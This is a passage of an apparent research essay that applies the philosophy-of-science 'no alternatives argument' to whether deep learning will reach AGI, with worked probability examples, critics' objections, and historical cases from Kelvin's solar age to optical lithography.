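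Dawid and colleagues proved a second version of the theorem that allows for the possibility of infinitely many alternative theories. It holds for anyone who gives that possibility a probability below 100%, so a sceptic can reject the argument on this ground only if they are certain that the number of alternatives is infinite.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 30% chance that H has few alternatives and a 70% chance that it has many. H has a 90% chance of being adequate if alternatives are few and a 40% chance if they are many. Before anyone searches for alternatives, the probability that H is adequate is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 55\%$.

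The search is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are few alternatives, scientists are certain to find none. If there are many, scientists have a 20% chance of finding none when the search is easy and a 90% chance when it is hard. The table lists the four possible situations.

| Alternatives | Search | Prior probability | Chance of finding none | Probability of this row and a failed search | The same, with H adequate |
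|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Easy | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.135 |
| Few | Hard | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.135 |
| Many | Easy | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.028 |
| Many | Hard | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.126 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.685 | 0.424 |

After a failed search, the probability of H is 0.424 / 0.685, or about 62%. The rearranged formula gives the same increase of seven percentage points. With many alternatives the search fails 55% of the time on average, so

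$$P(T \mid F) - P(T) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.7 \times (0.9 - 0.4) \times (1 - 0.55)}{0.685} \approx 0.07.$$

The probability that the search was hard rises more, from 50% to about 68%. The two "hard" rows add up to 0.465, and 0.465 / 0.685 is about 68%. So the failed search is better evidence that the problem is hard than that the theory is right.

Dawid and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They note that a failed search could be stronger evidence that a problem is too complicated for current science than it is for the theory, depending on the numbers used. In a blog post about the paper, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger say the support for the theory may even be negligible.

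The quality of the search also matters. If we knew the search was easy, failing to find an alternative would raise the probability of H from 55% to 74%. If we knew it was hard, the probability would rise only to 56%. Now suppose hardly anyone looked, so that even with many alternatives the chance of finding none was 95% in an easy search and 99% in a hard one. The probability of H would then stay at 55%, because people who don't look for alternatives will fail to find them however many there are.

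### Telling few rivals from a weak search

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, concedes that a failed search for alternatives to a theory can't by itself show that few exist, since perhaps scientists "just have not been diligent or clever enough". He therefore turns to the field's record. If earlier theories in the field also had no known alternatives and usually passed their later tests, then alternatives in that field are probably scarce. A lack of cleverness might explain why nobody found a competitor, but not why the theories kept turning out right.

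Dawid's third kind of evidence is that a theory built to solve one problem unexpectedly explains others. If only a few theories are possible, each has to cover many problems, so such surprises should be common. But the problems may have a deeper connection that has nothing to do with the theory. Dawid thinks that none of the three arguments is strong alone, but that two or three together can be. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, a 2023 paper on the early universe, likewise calls unconceived alternatives the obvious weakness of the no-alternatives argument and says that it needs support from other arguments.

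### What the critics dispute

The most basic objection is to A4 and comes from van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, who asks why a theory's probability should depend on how many alternatives it has. Scientists don't pick theories at random, so we can't divide the probability equally among the candidates. And to argue that scientists are more likely to have chosen well from a shorter list is already to treat facts about scientists as evidence about the world. An empiricist who rejects that kind of evidence will also reject A4, so van Basshuysen thinks the proof can convince only people who were already convinced.

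Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which ten hypotheses each have a probability of 10%, and the first five imply some background hypothesis, which therefore starts at 50%. Then someone rules out the first. He argues that the second to fifth should now fall slightly below 10%, because the background hypothesis has become less likely. But this counts the same evidence twice. Ordinary updating already lowers the background hypothesis to 4/9 while raising each of the nine remaining hypotheses to 1/9, about 11%.

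His broader point holds despite the mistake. The probability of a theory "given $k$ alternatives" depends on which alternatives they are and on how we learned the number. If two theories rest on the same assumption, discovering that one fails can be evidence against the other. This matters for AI because several proposed rivals to LLMs are also trained neural networks.

A2 matters less because Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general theorem that doesn't require the number of alternatives to be independent of the difficulty of the problem.

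Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that nothing in the model guarantees more than a negligible increase in a theory's probability. An increase of a thousandth of a percentage point would satisfy the theorem. Dawid takes him to mean that the effect is significant only if someone rigs, or "gerrymanders", the prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

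In the worked example, the same failed search raises the probability of H from 42.5% to about 44% if the prior on few alternatives is only 5%, and from 80% to 84% if that prior is 80%. Dawid may well be right that a successful field justifies the higher prior. But then most of the support for H comes from the field's record, since H was already at 80% before anyone took the failed search into account.

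In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016) calls such arguments valuable but too weak to make a theory reliable, which he thinks only empirical evidence can do. Dardashti and Hartmann answer that he confuses confirming a theory with accepting it. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1% to 5% confirms it, though nobody should accept it at 5%. Both sides can be right, because a rise from 55% to 62% supports a theory but is far too little to settle the question.

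### Rival routes and the sufficiency claim

To apply the model to deep learning, let $Y$ be the number of rival routes to AGI and $F$ the observation that nobody has found one that works as well as deep learning. The result depends on which claim about deep learning we use as $T$.

Methods, unlike theories, don't exclude one another, so deep learning would be no less capable of reaching AGI if ten other ways to build it existed. If the number of rival routes makes no difference to the sufficiency claim, then $t_k$ is the same for every $k$, which violates A5. Every term in the proof's sum is then zero, so the failed search doesn't change the probability of the sufficiency claim.

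The dependence may even be reversed. If many different methods could produce general intelligence, then producing it is probably not very hard, and deep learning is more likely to be one of the methods that work. In that case $t_k$ rises with $k$, and A4 is false. Eva and Hartmann (2017) proved that the failed search then lowers the probability of the hypothesis, although *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* is about a different question, whether having no good argument for a claim is evidence against it.

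For example, suppose deep learning has a 50% chance of being sufficient if rival routes are few and a 70% chance if they are many. With the same priors and the same search as before, the failed search lowers the probability that deep learning is sufficient from 64% to 61%. Similarly, if every climber who tried another side of a mountain has turned back, that is a reason to suspect that the mountain is hard to climb. Some people cite the failure of every other approach as a reason to think that deep learning will reach general intelligence, but it is, if anything, evidence against that.

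The one exception is that if some method must work and no other method does, then deep learning works. Dardashti and Hartmann assume that at least one theory is adequate and call this assumption innocuous, but the corresponding assumption about methods is substantial. Evolution shows that general intelligence is possible, but the evolved brain is itself a rival route, so it can't support the claim that deep learning has no rivals. If we instead count only the routes that engineers could build in the next few decades, nothing guarantees that any of them works.

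The no-barrier premise of the eliminative argument fits the theorem better. Let $Y$ now be the number of barriers that would stop present methods from reaching AGI, and let $F$ be the fact that nobody has established one. More barriers would make present methods less likely to suffice and a search for barriers less likely to fail, so the theorem applies, and the failure to establish a barrier supports the claim that present methods suffice. Still, critics have proposed several barriers, and whether any of them is real is disputed. Eva and Hartmann also warn against "selective epistemic vision", their term for counting the missing arguments on one side only. Nobody has shown that present methods suffice either, and by the same reasoning, that failure counts against the claim that they do.

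### Rival routes and the first-arrival claim

The first-arrival claim is about a race, so the number of competitors matters. Suppose present methods have a probability $s$ of being sufficient, and each working rival route independently has a probability $q$ of getting there before them. Then

$$t_k = s(1-q)^k,$$

which falls as $k$ rises, as A4 requires. With $s = 80\%$ and $q = 5\%$, the first-arrival claim has a probability of 80% if there are no rival routes and about 48% if there are ten. If no routes has a prior of 30% and ten routes a prior of 70%, the first-arrival claim starts at 58%, and the failed search from the worked example raises it to 62%. The sufficiency claim stays at 80% throughout. (If extra routes also suggested that AGI is easier to build, $s$ would rise with $k$. A4 would then hold only if the extra competition outweighed this.)

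The other assumptions fit AI less well than physics. Under A1, the failed search matters only through what it reveals about the number of rivals, but for AI it probably matters in two other ways. First, it suggests that AGI is hard to build by any method, which counts against the sufficiency claim and therefore against the first-arrival claim. Second, it gives deep learning a head start, because an undiscovered route can't produce AGI until somebody thinks of it and develops it. Even if we knew that exactly ten rival routes existed, it would help deep learning that all ten were still undiscovered. If AGI is only a few years away, this head start may well be stronger evidence for first arrival than anything the search reveals about the number of routes, though it is worth much less if AGI is decades away.

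A2 is doubtful too, because if general intelligence is hard to produce, working methods are probably both rarer and harder to find. Herzberg's theorem suggests this doesn't ruin the argument, but it makes the size of the effect harder to estimate.

A3 seems safe, since it is hard to see how extra routes could make researchers less likely to find one when the difficulty of the search is held fixed. Most of the conditions in A5 are also easy to meet, because hardly anyone is certain how many routes exist. But the strength of the argument depends on how much more likely the search was to fail with few routes than with many, and that depends on how hard the AI field has looked. If most researchers work on the method that already produces results, the example's 95% and 99% figures may be closer to the truth than its 20% and 90% figures.

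### Rival explanations

Theories do compete to explain why deep learning has succeeded so far. One explanation is that the models are acquiring general intelligence. The more alternatives fit the record, the less confident we should be in that explanation, so A4 holds. If a long search had found no alternative, the theorem would support that explanation and, indirectly, the sufficiency claim, which partly rests on it.

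But TsviBT has already offered another explanation, that the models mostly absorb what people have worked out. New evidence may rule it out, but until then $F$ is false. *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment* (De Baerdemaeker and Dawid, 2022) discusses a case in physics where people also argued from a lack of alternatives even though a well-known one existed. Stars far from the centre of a galaxy orbit faster than the visible matter can explain. Most cosmologists infer invisible "dark matter", while a small group follows Mordehai Milgrom, who proposed in 1983 to change the law of motion at very low accelerations instead.

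Milgrom's theory, MOND, predicts several regularities in galaxies surprisingly well. Its defenders say that dark matter isn't a proper competitor because its supporters can adjust it to fit almost any galaxy, which makes it unfalsifiable. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid answer that such conditions on what counts as a competitor have no bearing on whether a theory is likely to be right. Anyone can leave a theory without rivals by adding conditions until only that theory meets them.

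In AI, someone might likewise dismiss a rival approach because it can't match LLMs on today's tests with today's budgets. That requirement is relevant to which method reaches general intelligence first. It is much less relevant to whether the rival could work, and irrelevant to whether a rival explanation of deep learning's success is correct.

### What narrows the space of methods

Failing to find a rival theory counts most as evidence when strict requirements leave little room for one. Particle physicists had such requirements when they came to trust the Higgs mechanism, before the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012. Any alternative had to keep their existing theory mathematically consistent and fit the data they had already collected.

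Requirements on a method for building AGI are looser. It has to run on hardware that people can make, learn from data that people can get, and cost no more than somebody will pay. These limits exclude many methods as too expensive, but they barely constrain how a method works internally. The brain reaches general intelligence through a learning process that looks quite unlike pretraining on text, which suggests that the range of possible methods is wide. Researchers also have no established theory of intelligence, so they can't rule out whole families of methods on paper the way physicists can rule out inconsistent theories.

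A coarse list of alternatives is sometimes complete. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid note that if the stars in a galaxy move too fast, then either there is more mass than we can see or the laws of physics are different from what we thought. If one option fails, the other must be right. In AI, the obvious complete list is "present methods or something else", but "something else" isn't a method anyone could test and reject.

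The result also depends on what counts as a separate alternative. Dawid and colleagues leave this to scientists, but specify that changing a detail, such as the value of a parameter, doesn't create a new theory. Physicists argued for the Higgs mechanism as a general principle and stayed open about which specific model was right. An AI researcher could similarly argue that AGI will come from trained neural networks of some kind. Such a broad family has fewer known rivals, so the argument is stronger. But the family also includes LeCun's architecture, so the conclusion would no longer support the first-arrival claim, which is about present methods. It would also be little help in predicting which of today's alignment methods will still apply.

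Dawid's two supporting arguments only partly help the case for deep learning. The field's record includes the scaling laws, which are a good reason to expect the next model to have a lower prediction error, but it also includes symbolic AI, whose supporters once reasoned in much the same way. The argument from unexpected success looks better, since developers trained networks to predict text and got systems that can write working software. Dawid's reservation still applies, because the tasks may be connected for a reason that has little to do with general intelligence, most obviously that people have written down many examples of all of them.

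A better search for rivals would strengthen the argument whether or not it found one. Dardashti and Hartmann say that failing to find alternatives is informative only if the community has really tried to explore the possibilities, and suggest that physicists may have to change how they work to meet this condition. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, thinks that several theories will always be able to fit the evidence, and wants researchers to put as much effort as possible into constructing them. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, disagrees with his critics about how much a lack of alternatives can show, but also concludes that taking the argument seriously is a reason to pursue other research programmes. Likewise, an AI developer who wants to cite the lack of rivals as evidence needs somebody to be seriously trying to build one.

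## What mature sciences and technologies overlooked, and what they got right

Experts who saw no rival to their theory or technology have sometimes been badly wrong and sometimes right. When they were wrong, the idea that eventually won was in at least one of three positions:

- Unconceived: nobody had thought of it.
- Conceived but dismissed: somebody had proposed it, and most experts had rejected or ignored it.
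- Conceived but not yet practicable: experts knew about it, but nobody could make it work.

Anyone who worries about dismissed ideas can reread them, and anyone who worries about impracticable ones can watch for better materials or faster computers. Darwin, Galton and Weismann would have needed a way to check for ideas that nobody had thought of, and no comparable check exists for those.

### Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age

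In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tried to work out how long the Sun had been shining by considering the sources of heat he could think of. He ruled out burning because the most energetic chemical reaction he knew of would fuel a body of the Sun's mass for only about 3,000 years. He also ruled out meteors still falling into the Sun, because they would have to form a cloud so dense that comets could hardly have passed through it unaffected. That left gravity, which would have heated the Sun through collisions if it had formed from smaller bodies falling together.

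For a uniform sphere of mass $M$ and radius $R$, the energy released is $3GM^2/5R$, where $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant. Dividing by $L$, the energy the Sun gives off each year, gives the time that this heat would last:

$$t = \frac{3GM^2}{5RL} \approx 20 \text{ million years}.$$

Repeating the calculation with modern values for the Sun gives about 19 million years, so the arithmetic was correct. Kelvin allowed that a denser centre might raise the figure to 50 or 100 million. He concluded that the Sun had most probably shone for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old.

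Kelvin acknowledged that he might have missed something. In a passage quoted in Kragh's *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (2016), he warned that sunlight would fail within some millions of years unless creation held "sources now unknown to us". But he attached this caveat only to his forecast of the Sun's future, though an unknown source would have undermined his figures for the past just as badly.

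Gravitational contraction remained the standard theory of the Sun's heat for about forty years, although nobody observed the Sun shrinking. Kelvin had reason to be careful, because his first estimate of the Sun's age, in 1854, had assumed a different mechanism and come to about 32,000 years. But he became more confident, and by 1887 he had settled on a maximum of 20 million years.

Most geologists and evolutionary biologists wanted the Earth to be at least 100 million years old. In 1878 the geologist James Croll objected that the Sun might have other sources of energy, even if physicists couldn't conceive of any. He was right, but the source he proposed, a collision between two fast-moving bodies, was wrong, and he could get almost any age from it by choosing their speed. The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin came closer in 1899, when he guessed that atoms might contain enormous energies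 that the conditions at the Sun's centre could release. Kragh calls this guess prophetic but purely speculative. In 1939 Hans Bethe worked out the nuclear reactions that power the Sun.

The true source was therefore unconceived in 1862. Critics could tell that the list was incomplete decades before anyone could complete it, because a neighbouring science had reached a conflicting answer. A similar warning about deep learning would have to come from some independent fact about intelligence that today's explanations can't account for. The best candidate is probably that children learn to talk from far less language than an LLM needs.

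### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and then moved apart. He pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America and the similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for half a century. Many explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener had suggested were far too weak to move a continent.

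Jeffreys was right about those forces. Around 1930 the geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but he had little direct evidence for it. In the 1960s researchers found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, which showed that new sea floor was forming there and spreading outwards. By the end of the decade most geologists had accepted that continents move.

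Continental drift was in print throughout, so the problem of unconceived alternatives doesn't explain why geologists rejected it. *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist* proposes a "problem of misleading evidence" as a second explanation of why scientists accepted theories that turned out to be wrong, and suggests that explaining the historical record probably requires both. Drift seems a good example of misleading evidence, because a sound calculation counted against the only version of the hypothesis that most geologists had seen.

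### The turbojet

By the early 1930s aircraft designers could still get more speed by adding power, but the engines were becoming absurdly large. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* describes an Italian racing plane of 1934 that reached 440 miles per hour with two 12-cylinder engines set back to back. Most people in the field expected further gains in speed to come the same way.

A few engineers saw that this couldn't go on. The historian Edward Constant later called their situation a "presumptive anomaly", in which the existing technology still works well, but scientific theory implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something radically different would do much better. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites his account as a case of engineers predicting a limit from fundamental physics.

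The limit concerns the tips of the propeller, which move forward with the aircraft while also going round. If the aircraft flies at speed $v$ and the tips circle at speed $u$, they move through the air at

$$\sqrt{v^2 + u^2}.$$

When an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second (about 450 miles per hour) with its propeller tips circling at 270, the tips move through the air at 336 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound. Above that speed, shock waves form on the blades and the propeller wastes much of its power. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of American aeronautical research, dates the start of such high-speed effects on the fastest aircraft to 1939.

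Inventors had been thinking about gas turbines since the early 1900s. In 1929 Frank Whittle, a trainee flying instructor in Britain, thought of using one to produce a jet instead of turning a propeller. According to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002), the head of his school told the Air Ministry about the invention, but the ministry thought it would burn too much fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* adds that A. A. Griffith, a government expert on turbines, favoured piston engines and had a conflict of interest. Whittle got his patent in 1930 but had no company to develop the engine until 1936. A German aircraft with an engine by Hans von Ohain made the first jet flight in 1939.

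The jet had therefore been conceived and dismissed, but it was also not yet practicable. The ministry's doubts had some basis, though they look foolish now. Even after Whittle found backers, he spent years struggling with materials and combustion. More support in 1930 would probably have brought the jet forward by a few years, but a working engine would still have taken time.

### Newell and Simon's missing competitors

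AI has its own example in the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, defended in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. It holds that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has what it needs for general intelligence, and that anything with general intelligence must be such a system. This implied that symbolic AI was sufficient to reach general intelligence and was the only way to get there.

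Most of their evidence was positive. Programs could solve puzzles and play chess, and models of symbol manipulation fitted what people said as they solved problems. But they also cited as negative evidence "the absence of specific competing hypotheses as to how intelligent activity might be ...". They looked for competitors mainly in psychology and considered two, behaviourism and Gestalt theory. They argued that nobody had shown that either theory had a mechanism that could handle complex tasks, and that both theories were far less specific than a computer program.

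Several of their other arguments have close counterparts today. In ten or fifteen years, chess programs had gone from playing by the rules to competing with serious amateurs. If the approach had limits, they had "not yet become apparent". And progress had depended mainly on the field's rather modest resources, which suggests that more resources would have produced more progress. Supporters of deep learning can make all three arguments with much stronger evidence, since their systems do far more than play chess, but they would still be inferring that there are no limits because none have appeared so far.

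Their list of competitors left out neural networks, which researchers had been building since the 1950s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a discouraging analysis of the simplest networks in 1969, and many people in AI had lost interest. Like the jet, neural networks were dismissed and also not yet practical. Even a sympathetic reader in 1975 could not have trained one to do much with the computers and data of the time.

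Nobody has refuted the hypothesis or proved that symbolic programs can't reach general intelligence, and every artificial neural network runs on a digital computer, which manipulates symbols in a broad sense. But Newell and Simon meant something more specific than that a computer can reach general intelligence, and anyone who relied on their argument to predict which method would lead the field for the next fifty years would have been wrong.

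| Confident view | What won | First proposed | Working or widely accepted | Position when experts held the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity heats the Sun (1862) | Nuclear fusion | 1920s | 1939 | Unconceived |
| Continents stay put (1912 to the 1960s) | Drift, as plate tectonics | 1912 | Late 1960s | Dismissed |
| Fast aircraft need propellers (about 1930) | Turbojet | 1929 | 1939 | Dismissed and not yet practicable |
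| Intelligence needs symbol manipulation (1975) | Trained neural networks | 1950s | 2010s | Dismissed and not yet practicable |

In three of these four cases, somebody had already proposed the idea that eventually succeeded. These cases don't show that most misses are like this, because people retell the stories of those who were later proved right, such as Wegener and Whittle, and an alternative nobody conceived of has no such person. Still, they give some reason to think that if deep learning has a successor, the idea may already be in the literature and look unpromising.

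### The Higgs boson and supersymmetry

Particle physics has produced the best-known success of a no-alternatives argument, and also a disappointment. Dawid and colleagues recount that from the 1980s, physicists strongly believed that only some form of the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, could account for their data. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012.

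The argument was strong partly because of a calculation. Without the Higgs or something that did the same job, the existing theory gave probabilities above 100% for certain collisions at roughly the energies the LHC could reach. So physicists knew they would find something new in that range, even if it wasn't the Higgs.

Many of the same physicists also expected the LHC to find supersymmetry. The theory gives every known particle a partner, and in its low-energy version the partners are light enough for the LHC to produce. It would explain why the Higgs boson is so light, and it also supplied a candidate for dark matter and made the strengths of three forces converge at high energies. Dawid would count such unexpected successes as evidence for a theory. Yet the LHC has found no partner particles so far, and its experiments have ruled out many of the simplest versions. Supersymmetry may still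 hold at energies the LHC can't reach.

Unlike the Higgs, the partners aren't needed for the equations to work. Without them, though, two large numbers have to cancel almost exactly, which many physicists consider an implausible coincidence. Physicists also knew of other possible explanations, such as extra dimensions or a composite Higgs, and it was possible that the coincidence had no explanation, so the lack of alternatives was never as complete as it was for the Higgs.

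On this point deep learning is more like supersymmetry, because no calculation shows that general intelligence must appear within the range of computing power that developers can afford. But deep learning has produced systems that work, whereas supersymmetry has never had direct experimental support. The comparison should therefore lower confidence in the eliminative argument but not in the direct evidence.

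### The long life of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Henderson studied why experts kept predicting, from 1977 onwards, that this technique was about to reach its physical limit. The smallest feature it can print has size

$$r = k_1\frac{\lambda}{A},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $A$ is the numerical aperture (a measure of the size of the lens) and $k_1$ depends on the chemicals and the process. The experts thought that $k_1$ was about 1, that $A$ could not exceed about 0.167, and that wavelengths below 0.24 micrometres would be impractical. The limit was then 0.24 / 0.167, or about 1.4 micrometres. They expected electron beams or X-rays, which have far shorter wavelengths, to take over.

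The figure for $A$ came partly from what customers wanted. A larger lens prints finer detail but stays in focus over a shorter depth,

$$d = k_2\frac{\lambda}{A^2},$$

with $k_2$ about 0.5. Chipmakers wanted the depth of focus to be at least three times the feature size. Setting $d = 3r$, the wavelength cancels and

$$A = \frac{k_2}{3k_1} = \frac{0.5}{3} \approx 0.17.$$

As chipmakers learned to control their processes better, they accepted a depth equal to the feature size. The 3 in the formula became a 1, and the largest usable aperture rose to 0.5. Lens makers, particularly Nikon and Canon, learned to build much larger lenses. The wider aperture alone reduced the limit to 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.48 micrometres. Better chemicals and process control brought $k_1$ down to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in the laboratory, which roughly halved the limit again. The laws of physics had always allowed these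 improvements, but the experts had worked with the same equipment for so long that they mistook its current performance for a fixed limit.

The experts of Henderson's own day then made the same mistake. In 1994 they put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres, which implied that a replacement was three or four years away. Griff Resor, writing in a trade magazine, describes a later industry plan in which optical lithography would end at 0.13 micrometres and one of four candidates would succeed it. That plan also proved wrong. One of the four, extreme ultraviolet light, entered mass production around 2019, two decades late. Whether this counts as the end of optical lithography depends on whether one calls it a new technology or optical lithography at a shorter wavelength. It is similarly hard to decide which changes to LLMs would count as a new paradigm.

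The challengers failed despite having money and technical ability. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to the engineer Fabian Pease, researchers used electron beams to draw lines narrower than 0.1 micrometres as early as 1960, so electron beams had better resolution from the start. He concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, but at least in this case people searched seriously for a rival.

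Predictions from physics probably work for propellers and fail for lithography partly because no supplier can improve the speed of sound, whereas suppliers could improve almost everything in the lithography formula. But Henderson points out that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have described this as the inevitable result of a formula. An old technology can also improve late and still be replaced. She mentions that gas lighting improved so much when electric light appeared that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young company, but electric light still replaced it.

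For AI, the lithography case is mainly a warning to critics. Estimates of when developers will run out of human text depend on an assumption about how much a model can learn from each page, and that amount may turn out to be as adjustable as the aperture of a lens. The case gives less support to people who expect AGI, because a lower prediction error may not give customers exactly what they want, as a smaller feature size did for chipmakers' customers.

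### How often theories fall

Individual cases don't show how common such misses are, because writers choose them to make a point. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, tried to avoid this problem by sampling at random. He searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", which gave 1,046 entries, and drew 40 of them. He classed what 32 of these entries describe (80%) as still accepted by scientists, three (7.5%) as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis), and five as debated.

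The sorting is disputable, since the debated group includes jumping genes, which biologists have accepted for decades. The 40 entries also aren't fully independent, because "covalent bonds", "polar bond", "valence bonds" and "molecular orbital" would mostly be accepted or rejected together. Even 40 independent entries would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

Selection is a bigger problem, because reference books give most of their space to what scientists now believe. Suppose there are 100 fields and each has changed its theory three times, leaving 300 discarded theories and 100 current ones. The true failure rate is then 75%. But a dictionary that lists all 100 current theories and only one in 37 of the discarded ones would contain about eight failures among 108 entries, or about 7.5%. Mizrahi replies that his sources cover the history of science and include discarded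 theories such as phlogiston. That is true, but nobody knows what proportion of the discarded theories they include.

He also sampled 50 life sciences journal articles that used the word "posit" or its variants, and found 32 current posits, compared with 12 on the philosopher Larry Laudan's well-known list of abandoned ones. This comparison adds very little, because articles from 1982 to 2016 would be expected to discuss current ideas, and the length of Laudan's list reflects how many examples he chose to give.

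Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, takes a different approach and measures history by work instead of years. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If output doubles every $T$ years, the share of all work ever done that falls within the last $t$ years is

$$1 - 2^{-t/T}.$$

With $T = 22$, and counting back from 2009, this gives about 84% of all scientific work since 1950 and 95% since 1915. Fahrbach's own figures are at least 80% and 95%. Scientists abandoned all the theories on Laudan's list more than a century ago, so during the first 5% of scientific work, and philosophers have offered hardly any examples from the other 95%.

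The formula gives the same result at any date. Someone in 1900 could have calculated that 84% of all scientific work had taken place since 1841 and that most of the famous revolutions were older than that. They would have felt safe in accepting the ether and Kelvin's account of the Sun. Fahrbach, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, calls this the objection from the past. He answers that today's best theories, such as evolution and the germ theory of disease, have passed far more and better tests than any theory that later fell. This defends those theories well, but its strength comes from the tests, and the growth of science by itself adds little. The defence therefore doesn't apply to a field with rapidly growing output and few decisive tests.

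Rates also vary widely between fields. Fahrbach cites a review of 49 clinical studies, each with more than 1,000 citations, that reported an effective treatment. Later studies at least as large and as careful contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects in another 16%. That is nearly a third of the most influential results in a field with controlled trials, although researchers may have been especially keen to recheck famous claims.

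There is no comparable rate for technologies. Historians who study how one technology replaced another begin with cases where a replacement happened, so they leave out failed challengers such as X-ray lithography. The research group AI Impacts has looked for abrupt jumps in technological performance and found some, including nuclear weapons, but it concentrated on trends where somebody already suspected a jump. A jump in performance is also different from a change of method. The circuits printed on chips shrank fairly steadily through several changes of lens and light source, and an entirely new method can start out worse than the old one, as jet engines did in fuel efficiency.

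These figures don't yield a number that applies to deep learning, but they do rule out extreme positions. If dominant theories were nearly always overturned, it would be hard to explain why atomic theory and evolution have survived so much testing. The opposite view, that dominant theories are hardly ever overturned, relies on samples that leave out most of the ones that were.

### What kind of field AI is

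The relevant history depends on the claim. When developers predict that the next model will do better than the last, they are extending a measured engineering trend, and the history of lithography supports them. Incumbent technologies with large budgets and many suppliers tend to find ways around their supposed limits, so a critic who predicts that a single obstacle will stop progress by a given date is likely to be wrong.

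AI looks more like a young science when people explain why the models succeed and conclude that the same process will lead to general intelligence. It has no theory with a record close to that of evolution or germ theory, and its researchers changed their main method within living memory. Kelvin is the better comparison, though he had advantages that AI researchers lack, since he could rely on well-tested laws of energy and calculate correctly.

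Physicists predicted the Higgs boson using a theory that had passed decades of precise tests and that let them work out where it would break down. AI researchers have no such theory. They might still be right that deep learning has no serious rival, but they lack that kind of support. The claim that deep learning will reach general intelligence first is in a better position here than the claim that deep learning is sufficient to reach it, because a race between methods is an engineering matter, and in engineering a method that is better in principle can fail for decades to displace the incumbent.

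## What recent AI results show about whether present methods suffice

People who think present methods suffice can argue from what the models already do, rather than from the lack of rival methods. The models do far more than Newell and Simon's programs did. By December 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they were speeding up research on their own successors. The main doubt is how well success on these tasks, most of which a computer can grade, predicts success in the rest of intellectual work.

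### What a scaling law measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers score it by its loss, the prediction error in the scaling law $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

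In 2020 researchers at OpenAI put $\alpha$ at about 0.05 for language models. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$. A loss of 2 falls to 1.78, and the typical probability rises from 14% to 17%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the computing power, about a million times. (Later versions of the law add a constant, because nobody could predict some tokens however good the model was.)

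A language model's loss is an average over tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on solving a hard reasoning problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to being certain of it. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to zero, but its average loss falls by only 0.0046, which is hard to notice when the average is around 2. A model can therefore get much better at reasoning while its loss barely improves, and a large improvement in loss can come mostly from better recall of trivia. This complicates the argument for both sides, because slower improvement in the loss wouldn't prove that abilities had stalled either.

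Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, accepts the scaling laws but argues that scaling alone can't produce AGI. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from fields including anthropology and law, and argues that progress on one can't supply the others. Some concern what an agent needs to take part in a legal order. It isn't obvious that a machine would need those to do most people's jobs, and we have to look at the tasks in those jobs to find out.

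### Task length and the speed of research

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, which the model may finish in minutes.

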